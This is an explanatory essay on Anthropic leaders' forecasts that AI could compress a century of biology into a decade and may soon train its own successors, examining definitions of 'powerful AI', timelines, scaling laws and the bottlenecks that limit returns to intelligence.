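# Anthropic's leaders on AI-compressed scientific progress and AI that builds its successors

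## Who said what, and when

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since October 2024, its leaders have put forward two linked ideas about where AI is heading. They think AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but no faster, because experiments and institutional processes take time. They also report that AI is already speeding up AI research, and they expect a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI systems train their own successors.

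Most of the statements come from three of Anthropic's co-founders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has written the most. He began as a biologist, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he recalls moving to AI in 2014 because he had become convinced it would eventually be the best way to speed up biomedical research. By 2016, well before Anthropic existed, he was also working on the risks of AI. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, started out as a theoretical physicist, according to the notes to Y Combinator's *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), a talk he gave to start-up founders. Jack Clark is head of public benefit and leads The Anthropic Institute, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of May 2026 described as part research arm, part early-warning system. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose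 alongside the shareholders' profit.

### Models, training and scaling laws

Engineers train a model rather than writing its abilities line by line. Its core is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, developers run a vast amount of human writing through the network, which predicts each next word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. After many repetitions, the network predicts text well and has picked up a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. In post-training, developers set the model tasks, score its performance and adjust the parameters again to make it a usable assistant. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says this process is more like "growing" something than "building" it, and warns that many things can go wrong. A frontier model is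 among the most capable AI models of its time.

Each training run involves a lot of human work, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Clark, divides into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which ideas to try next. Anthropic's leaders mean both kinds of work when they talk about AI speeding up AI development.

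Their confidence that models will keep improving rests largely on scaling laws. Kaplan, in an interview of 2023, described these as a predictable relationship between a model's performance and the amount of data and computing power ("compute") that goes into training it. The usual form is a power law:

L = a·C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the compute, L is the model's average error in predicting text, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If b is 0.05, using ten times the compute reduces the error to 89% of its original value, and using a hundred times reduces it to 79%. The improvement is small for the money, but a developer can forecast it before buying the chips, and so can use the results of smaller training runs to plan a much larger one.

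Amodei uses the term to mean more than a formula for errors in predicting text. He writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the laws. In his version, AI gets predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill that Anthropic can measure as it is given more compute and more training tasks. This is a generalisation from the record, which by his count in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) now covers more than a decade.

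He also often speaks of "the exponential", which can mislead here because the formula above does not include time and shows diminishing returns. Capability grows quickly from year to year only while developers keep multiplying the compute or find methods that get more out of it. Amodei grants that the trend may not continue. Favaro and Clark allow that the curve may be S-shaped, flattening as returns to scale fall or as chips and electricity run short. They think this unlikely, and say that none of the capabilities they can measure has started to flatten.

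### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from human level to far beyond it, which is separate from when AI reaches human level. Someone could expect human-level AI next year followed by slow progress, or expect it in thirty years followed by a takeoff that lasts a month. Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much time everyone else has to respond. A legislature that needs several years to pass a law can respond, perhaps clumsily, to a takeoff that lasts twenty years, but not to one that lasts six weeks.

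People who expect a fast takeoff usually think it will come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and trains a more capable successor, which then does the same. If each round is quicker than the last, the result could be an intelligence explosion, which Clark explained to Axios as AI systems suddenly starting to improve at blinding speed. Others doubt this will happen. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, records that experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, and that some see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The report still concludes that such an acceleration is possible and warrants preparation now.

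In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little because data and social factors already limit the pace of progress. His five to ten years begin once powerful AI exists, by which he means AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for days or weeks. He mostly leaves aside the question of when such AI will arrive.

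"Fast takeoff" can mean that AI models improve rapidly or that their effects on the world arrive rapidly, a distinction that helps in reading the later statements. A person can consistently expect the first without the second. Favaro and Clark, for example, describe a future in which models improve as fast as the supply of compute allows, but bottlenecks elsewhere still limit how quickly most people's lives change.

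### The statements

*Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in October 2024. Amodei opened it by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI until then. One reason was that he expected market forces to deliver many of the benefits whatever he said, whereas the risks depended on what people chose to do, so talking about risks could change more. He also feared sounding like a propagandist, because an AI company that lists the benefits of AI may seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance term for promoting what you own.

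Grandiosity put him off as well. He disliked hearing heads of AI companies discuss the future as though it were their personal mission to bring it about, like a prophet leading a people to salvation. And he wanted to keep clear of science fiction. Talk of uploaded minds and space exploration, he wrote, leads people to take the claims less seriously, and it brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. (He was not saying that the technologies were impossible. His complaint was about tone.)

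He wrote the essay anyway because he thought that fear alone was a poor motive and that people needed something to fight for. He called his predictions guesses that "could very easily be wrong", and suggested that specialists in biology, economics and international relations get together and write a better version.

Amodei added that he and Anthropic would probably keep talking mainly about risks, and for the most part they have. Kaplan gave his best-known warning in an interview with The Guardian, reported in December 2025 in *'Ultimate risk': AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control* (Booth, 2025). Booth gives 2030 as the date by which humanity must choose. *Risky Business*, Landymore's account of the same interview, adds that Kaplan thought the choice could come as soon as 2027. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain*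 (2026) introduced on the 26th as a sequel to the essay on benefits. Amodei set himself rules for discussing risk much like his earlier rules for discussing benefits. One was to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

From May, the statements became more frequent, and more of them included data. Clark gave Axios a forecast the same week the Institute released its research agenda, a five-page document in which Anthropic promised to publish more about how AI tools had sped up its own work. Favaro and Clark published *When AI builds itself* in June, with internal company figures. That month Amodei also released *Policy on the AI Exponential*, along with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models.

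In September, Anthropic's CEO went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which CBS News covered on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Within the week, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had both responded favourably. Anthropic then published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Headlines focused on Claude's share of the research, as in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, published on 17 September.

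| Date | Statement | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI could bring a century of biology within a decade |
| December 2025 | Kaplan, in an interview with Booth | By 2030 humanity must decide whether to let AI train itself |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI may be one to two years from building the next AI on its own |
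| May 2026 | Clark, to Axios, alongside the Institute's research agenda | A chance of over 60% that AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | AI already speeds up Anthropic's work, but people still set its direction |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Governments should require safety tests of frontier models |
| September 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities |
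| September 2026 | Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
| November 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Principles for AI legislation, and steps Anthropic takes voluntarily |

The dates in these statements refer to different events. Clark's 2028 is for an AI system that can make a better version of itself when a person tells it to, with no further help. Kaplan's 2027 to 2030 is for a decision by people, which could come before that capability is complete. Amodei mostly dates powerful AI. In October 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one to two years away, and in June he thought it likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". His earliest date has moved later as it got close,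 but this does not show that the first essay was wrong, because he said in both of the first two that powerful AI might take considerably longer.

The statements also differ in kind. Amodei's essays, published on his personal site, are arguments, and most of the numbers in them come from his own judgement. *When AI builds itself* and the September measurements are company publications that report internal data Anthropic selected and defined. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems to monitor metrics like the September figures and verify its safety practices.

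### Anthropic's commercial position

The speakers have a large financial interest in how people see AI. Booth described Kaplan as a co-owner of Anthropic and put the company's value at $180 billion in December 2025. Karpf wrote that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion, the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. Karpf also wrote that the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and judged that it was outdoing OpenAI.

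Axios took the warnings from the Institute seriously but called the Institute's research agenda "a positioning play". Karpf objects that the man asking the industry to slow down runs the company currently in the lead.

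## What "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" means

The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast start when powerful AI first exists, so checking the forecast requires knowing what counts as powerful AI. He gave a definition in *Machines of Loving Grace*, summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and repeated the definition in January 2026.

### The definition

He has in mind a model, or several models working together, probably similar in form to today's language models. It has six properties:

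1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give or take instructions, all with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
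3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for itself.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
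6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular jobs.

By "intelligence" Amodei means a general ability to solve problems, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He acknowledges in a footnote that some researchers think intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, and he leaves that debate for another time. The debate matters for his definition because if the abilities are separate, an AI could be far above human level in one and poor at another, and "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" would have no clear meaning.

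He based the speed figure on 2024 models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes two minutes to read a 500-word page, and a person who types 40 words a minute takes more than twelve minutes to write one. The models were therefore about 60 times as fast as a person at reading and nearly 40 times as fast at writing. Larger models tend to run more slowly and newer chips run faster, and Amodei thought the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

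The requirement to work for days or weeks could refer to the AI's time or to the time a person would need. An AI that works for a week at ten times human speed does ten weeks of a person's work. Amodei's comparison with an employee suggests that he means tasks that would take a person days or weeks, which is also how researchers usually measure task length.

### Powerful AI, AGI and superintelligence

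Many people would call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Amodei dislikes the term because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered too much hype and science fiction. (His other suggestion was "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", which is more exact and much less catchy.)

He has a point that "AGI" is imprecise. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) reports that there is no agreed definition, and quotes the philosopher Raphaël Millière as saying that researchers "fundamentally disagree" about what AI would need to match human intelligence. METR, which tests what AI models can do, has used AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last months. AGI has not arrived by that standard. But Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told CNBC in January 2026 that AI had already passed human level by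 some definitions. Her clearest example was coding, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

AGI is mostly a matter of breadth. A system as good as an average office worker at every desk job would be AGI by many definitions, but it would fall well short of powerful AI, which has to beat the best scientists. Definitions of AGI also tend to leave out how many copies can run and how fast, and Amodei's prediction depends on both. A single AI as capable as a Nobel laureate, working at human speed, would not compress a century of biology into a decade.

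Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly everything. A single copy of powerful AI need not be that good, since it only has to be better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The whole population of copies might still achieve things that no group of people could. Amodei has not kept superintelligence and powerful AI entirely separate. The thought experiment in his January 2026 essay is about people "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", a higher standard than the definition he repeats a few paragraphs earlier.

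### Copies times speed

If N copies each think s times as fast as a person, together they do as much thinking as N × s people. A million copies at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 10 million people, and each copy does ten years of thinking in a calendar year. At a hundred times human speed, the million copies would match 100 million people.

The "millions" in the definition come from the fact that training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. As a rule of thumb, training a model on one word takes about three times as much computing as generating one word. Chips that trained a model on D words in T seconds can therefore generate about 3D/T words a second afterwards. If each copy writes r words a second, the number of copies is

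N ≈ 3D / (T·r)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion words in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The same chips could then run about a million copies, each producing ten words a second, roughly 15 times as fast as a person typing 40 words a minute. These are round numbers, and chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but the result is close to Amodei's.

The formula also implies a tradeoff between the number of copies and their speed. On the same chips, making every copy ten times as fast leaves at most a tenth as many. A developer would therefore need many more chips to reach the top of both ranges at once, with many millions of copies all running at a hundred times human speed.

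Amodei used larger numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Multiplying the two gives the thinking of 500 million people, fifty times the total for a million copies at tenfold speed. He may not have meant readers to multiply them, since the 50 million could already include the speed, as it would if five million copies each did the work of ten people. He also wrote that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but gave the geniuses only a tenfold advantage without explaining the difference. The figures were part of a scenario for a national security adviser, and Fortune (2026) reported its security warning. The figures are better read as an illustration than as an engineering estimate.

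N × s is also an upper limit on useful work. One reason is that an AI may write far more than a person would to reach the same answer, trying many approaches and discarding most of them. If it needs ten times as many words as a person does, the ten million workers do only the work of one million. Amodei's definition sets no limit on the cost of a task, so a system could meet it and still be too expensive for most research.

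Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, because they share the same parameters. Suppose n copies estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging a million copies' answers is no more accurate than averaging those of two independent advisers. This limit applies when the copies judge the same question, such as whether a surprising result is real. If they work on a million different problems, they still do a million problems' worth of work, although they will tend to fail on the same kinds of problem.

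The copies will also often have to wait. Amodei's definition includes this limit, since he writes that the physical world or slow software may hold the AI back. A copy waiting for cells to grow can work on something else, so the total amount of thinking need not fall, but the experiment still takes as long as the cells take to grow.

### How much of the definition AI meets in late 2026

| Property | December 2026 |
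|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Partly met: very strong in mathematics and programming, less even elsewhere |
| Uses every remote interface better than the best people | Partly met: models have the interfaces, but not that level of skill across the board |
| Works alone for days or weeks | Partly met: days on some software tasks, with about even odds of success |
| Controls physical tools through a computer | Met where the equipment accepts commands from software |
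| Runs as millions of fast copies | Speed met since 2024; the number of copies depends on the model's size and the chips available |
| Copies work alone or together | Partly met: agents work in teams, but not yet as reliably as good human teams |

AI's ability to work alone has improved especially quickly. Researchers measure it with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cited METR's estimate that Opus 4.5, a Claude model, had a time horizon of about four hours. In November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass 160 hours, or four working weeks, in a little over nine months. But an AI that fails half its tasks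 is too unreliable to leave alone for a month, and much scientific work, unlike METR's tasks, has no answer that anyone can check quickly.

AI has already done some of what Amodei listed under intelligence. It has proved famous theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and in June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was producing most of the code at major AI companies. But I don't think a system that could prove such theorems would count as powerful AI if it were poor at choosing which problems to work on. Amodei gives proving theorems as an example of what powerful AI can do, not as a sufficient test for it, and his notion of intelligence includes planning and creativity. The "virtual biologist" he describes designs experiments, invents methods and directs other people's work, and a system that did those things badly would not be doing a leading scientist's job.

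Such a system would still be enormously useful, because people could choose the problems and leave the AI to solve them. But few people have good research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and ten million AI workers would soon be waiting for them to choose more problems. So the system would not yet meet the definition, although a reader who checked only the examples of theorems and software might think it did.

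### When it might arrive

When Amodei named 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI, in October 2024, the start of that year was about fifteen months away.

Anthropic (2025) made a firmer forecast when it announced its recommendations for a national AI plan, which it sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025. It said that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay does not contain that forecast. Amodei had given 2026 as an early possibility and warned that powerful AI could take much longer. Anthropic turned the possibility into an expectation, narrowed the range of dates and left out the warning. Its definition still listed intelligence, interfaces, autonomy and control of physical equipment, but it omitted the millions of copies and their speed, and required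 only "matching" a Nobel Prize winner.

In January 2026, Amodei saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years, or between January 2027 and January 2028, and a very strong chance in the next few years. In June, he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, which suggested a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The near end of his range moved about 17 months, from the start of 2026 to the middle of 2027, while 20 months passed. Powerful AI was about fifteen months away at the earliest in the first statement and about twelve in the last. The date seems to keep receding, but his wording has also become stronger. In 2024 he said when powerful AI could arrive, and by June 2026 he said when it probably would if the trend held. The company's 2025 forecast is easier to test because its window closes in early 2027. The definition was only partly met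 as of December 2026, so that forecast looks likely to be too early, though a strong release in the next few months could still change that.

By September Amodei wanted powerful AI to arrive later, and he proposed a slowdown partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quoted him on the value of "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If developers slow down and powerful AI arrives in 2029, that would not show his forecast was wrong, because he had assumed the trend would continue.

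### What other people expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, reports much later dates, but for a different milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its survey of 20 April to 11 May. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which that would happen if it did. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

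The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years leave out the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Given that it does arrive, the experts put a quarter of the probability before about 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. (This combines medians from separate questions, so it is only approximate.)

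A system could meet the panel's definition of AGI without meeting Amodei's definition of powerful AI, and vice versa. The panel's AGI has to be good at every desk job, but it only has to beat a very good professional. Powerful AI can have gaps as long as it covers most of the relevant fields, but it has to beat a Nobel laureate and run as millions of copies. A system could meet Amodei's definition in 2028 and not meet the panel's for another decade because it was still bad at a few ordinary occupations or cost too much.

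There is some reason to expect earlier dates than the panel does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning of. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. At least one of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already looks too cautious. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model was at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. A forecast of 2050 for every desk job could still be right, since the last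 few occupations could take much longer than the first hundred.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey, found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This question is narrower than whether powerful AI will exist by then, because one discovery in one field would be enough. A person could answer yes and still think powerful AI was a long way off. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, also thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now.

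The survey covered 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and they linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment in much the same way. The researchers concluded that the groups had different experiences of AI's abilities rather than different theories of the labour market. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied 5.4% growth in US output for 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves explained more of that gap than anything else.

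Experience is a plausible explanation. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 26% of US adults and 59% of Anthropic staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI. But people who doubt that AI will have much effect are unlikely to join Anthropic, and its staff do a lot of the kind of work that AI is best at. Their 91% is useful evidence about what people inside a leading developer believe, but I would not treat it as a forecast independent of Amodei's.

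### Objections to the image

Amodei grants that the analogy is imperfect, because AI geniuses could have a much wider range of motives than people do, from complete obedience to something strange and alien. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the geniuses as part of the imagery AI companies use to sell AGI. That is a fair description of how the phrase gets used, and the 2025 announcement, for example, repeated the promise without the conditions. But this criticism doesn't settle whether a system that met all six conditions would do what Amodei expects.

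Uneven ability is a more serious problem. A human genius who can prove a hard theorem can usually also judge whether a colleague's idea is promising, notice a badly run experiment and remember what happened last month. People who hear "genius" expect all of these abilities, but AI does not reliably have them. Amodei could answer that a system with such gaps is not yet powerful AI, so the objection affects when it will arrive, not whether the image fits. I think that answer works, but it weakens his case for an early date, which rests on smooth improvement in the skills that developers can measure. A smooth average is a poor guide to when the weakest skill will be good enough. Amodei's related point about jobs would also apply to a research programme. While AI is better at only 90% of a job, he says, the other 10% keeps people busy and makes them more valuable.

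Because copies of a model share mistakes, the comparison to a country is flawed. Real countries get much of their scientific strength from disagreement between rival groups who trained in different places and want to prove each other wrong. A million copies of one model reviewing each other's work may all miss the same flaw. Amodei's definition allows for groups of copies with different extra training, and developers could also mix models from different companies. Either would help to the extent that it made errors less alike. In the formula above, cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the limit from two independent advisers to ten, which is still far fewer than a million.

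Scientists also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced biologist knows which cell line tends to misbehave, which supplier's antibody to avoid and whose published results to trust. Much of this knowledge lies in the habits of people who work in laboratories, so a model cannot learn it from text. Amodei's answer is that the AI can direct people or laboratory robots, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He makes a similar point about power in the later essay, noting that people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. Directing others would help an AI that cannot do physical work itself, but the head of a laboratory has usually spent years doing experiments first. An AI could gain the same experience by running experiments and seeing what goes wrong, and could share it with every copy at once. It could learn only as fast as the experiments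 ran, though, and Amodei accepts that the physical world imposes this kind of limit.

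## Marginal returns to intelligence and what limits them

How much a country of geniuses could achieve depends on what its projects need besides intelligence. Amodei thinks its effect would fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. He rejects the first extreme because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and even an AI that kept improving itself would need someone to build the hardware and run the biological experiments.

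For the second extreme, Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the political commentator Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the worry, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse data. His answer gives a reason to think intelligence would help, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much.

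### Planes and pilots

To consider how much more intelligence would help, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. Economists call the inputs to production, such as labour, land and capital, factors of production. The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Suppose it has 100 planes and 60 pilots. Each new pilot puts another plane in the air until there are 100 pilots. After that, hiring more pilots, however good they are, puts no more planes in the air, because planes have become the limiting factor.

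He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" More intelligence may greatly help someone stuck on a proof but not someone waiting for a culture to grow. (Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, quoted this passage in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).) The closest economic research that Amodei knows of concerns general purpose technologies, such as electricity, and the investments that have to accompany them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories.

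### Five limiting factors

Amodei guesses that five things can limit a project however much intelligence is applied to it. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, hardware takes time to build, people take time to reply, and even existing software can be slow. Scientists also often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If a project needs five such experiments of three months each, it takes fifteen months however many geniuses work on it. Amodei therefore thinks a project such as developing a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

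Effects that take decades to appear are especially hard to speed up. Anthropic gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use. Engineers have the same problem with a plastic seal that has to last forty years. They usually heat it so that it ages faster, then calculate how long it would last at normal temperatures. This works if heat speeds up the same chemical reactions that would destroy the seal in use. A smarter engineer could choose better tests, but an unforeseen kind of failure may still take forty years to show up.

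A project can also lack data. Amodei writes that particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

It can be hard to tell a lack of data from a lack of ideas. Astronomers knew about a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein completed the theory that explained it, general relativity, in 1915. Physics may again have the data and lack the theory, or it may need a bigger accelerator. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing this by giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether they can work out simple theories of them. If they succeed there but make no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test.

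More thinking about old data has limits. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that AI scientists couldn't skip experiments by searching large existing datasets, because correlation does not establish causation. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes an experiment in which Pal and colleagues had an AI system build a network of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the network farther from its starting point, although the system kept finding new connections. By then, an experiment might have been more useful than another round of thinking.

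Amodei's third factor is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. The standard example is the three-body problem, predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. A million times more precision extends it by only twenty. An enormously powerful AI would therefore predict these systems only a little further ahead than people and computers do now.

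But people can often control a system that they can't predict. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit under the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, which is a kind of three-body problem. Its engineers fire its thrusters briefly every few weeks to correct its course, so they don't need to predict years of drift. An AI could manage some complex systems this way if it could measure them often and correct them quickly. Amodei is sceptical that AI could centrally plan an economy, which he suspects behaves a bit like a chaotic system. He also reports a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who thinks companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to know enough about their customers to do better than a decentralised market would.

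Human constraints also limit the returns to intelligence. An AI with good values would not want to break laws, harm people or disrupt society to finish a project sooner, so it would have to work within people's habits, the behaviour of governments and rules on clinical trials. Amodei says regulations or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, though all three work well technically.

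Supersonic flight is a less clear case than he suggests. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, mainly because people on the ground would have heard the sonic boom. Better engineering could answer that objection by making the aircraft quieter, but it can't remove the need for a constraint whose purpose is to let people decide. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't bring an election forward from the date a constitution sets. Even an AI that could predict every vote could not replace the election, because a prediction doesn't give anyone the authority to govern. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes a similar point about research, which is that AI can improve the analysis behind a risky decision, but a person or an institution still has to answer for the outcome.

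Physical laws are the strictest of the five. Nothing travels faster than light, a stirred pudding does not unstir, and a chip becomes unreliable if it has too many transistors per square centimetre. Erasing one bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use thousands of times as much energy for each basic operation, so this limit is absolute but still a long way off. The speed of light already matters, because a signal to the other side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. For an AI that works at a hundred times human speed, that is like a person waiting 13 seconds for each reply, which would slow copies working closely together from different continents.

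### The short run and the long run

Amodei expects these limits to restrict progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them. Biologists might develop laboratory methods for learning what now takes experiments on live animals. Physicists could get a bigger particle accelerator. AI could also help people reform some of the rules and institutions that cause delay, within ethical limits. The laws of physics would remain, and the other limits might never disappear completely. He says the key question is how fast all this happens and in what order.

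The order matters because the work of getting round a limit has limits of its own. AI might design a new accelerator in a week, but governments would have to agree to pay for it and builders would have to dig the tunnel. Before biologists can rely on a test in cells instead of a test in animals, they have to run both and check that the results agree, so they need more animal experiments at first and fewer later. Getting round the limits may take three years in some fields and thirty in others.

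### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing makes the effect of waiting exact. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a calculation helps only as much as the rest of it allows. The usual statement of Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that can go faster, s is how many times faster that share goes, and S is the speed-up of the whole.

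Take a ten-year project in which one year, or 10%, is unavoidable waiting. If AI makes the other nine years' work go 100 times faster, it takes about 33 days. The whole project then takes a little under 1.1 years:

S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

If a ten-year project includes one year of waiting that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast AI could not finish it in less than a year, so the speed-up can't exceed 10 unless the wait gets shorter. Once AI does the other nine years of work a hundred times faster, doing that work infinitely fast would save only about another month. Halving the wait at that point would save six months and raise the overall speed-up to about 17. Before AI, halving the wait would have shortened the project by only 5%.

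Amdahl's law implies that anyone who predicts a tenfold speed-up, as Amodei does for biology, must believe that unavoidable delays account for at most a tenth of current research time. Anthropic has already encountered this limit in its own work. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees now have far more project ideas than they can pursue.

The law applies to how long one project takes, not to how many projects can run at once. With enough laboratories, a thousand projects could go through the same year-long wait at the same time.

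### Intelligence and everything else

Economists usually describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amount of each input. Let L be intelligence, K everything else that research needs, such as laboratories and instruments, and Y the rate of progress:

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

If L and K both equal 1, so does Y. With ten times the intelligence and the same laboratories, Y rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With unlimited intelligence it rises to 2. Keeping L at 10 and doubling K would raise Y more, to 3.3. When the inputs are equal, a small increase in either one has the same effect. Once L has reached 10 and K is still 1, a small increase in K adds a hundred times as much progress as the same increase in L.

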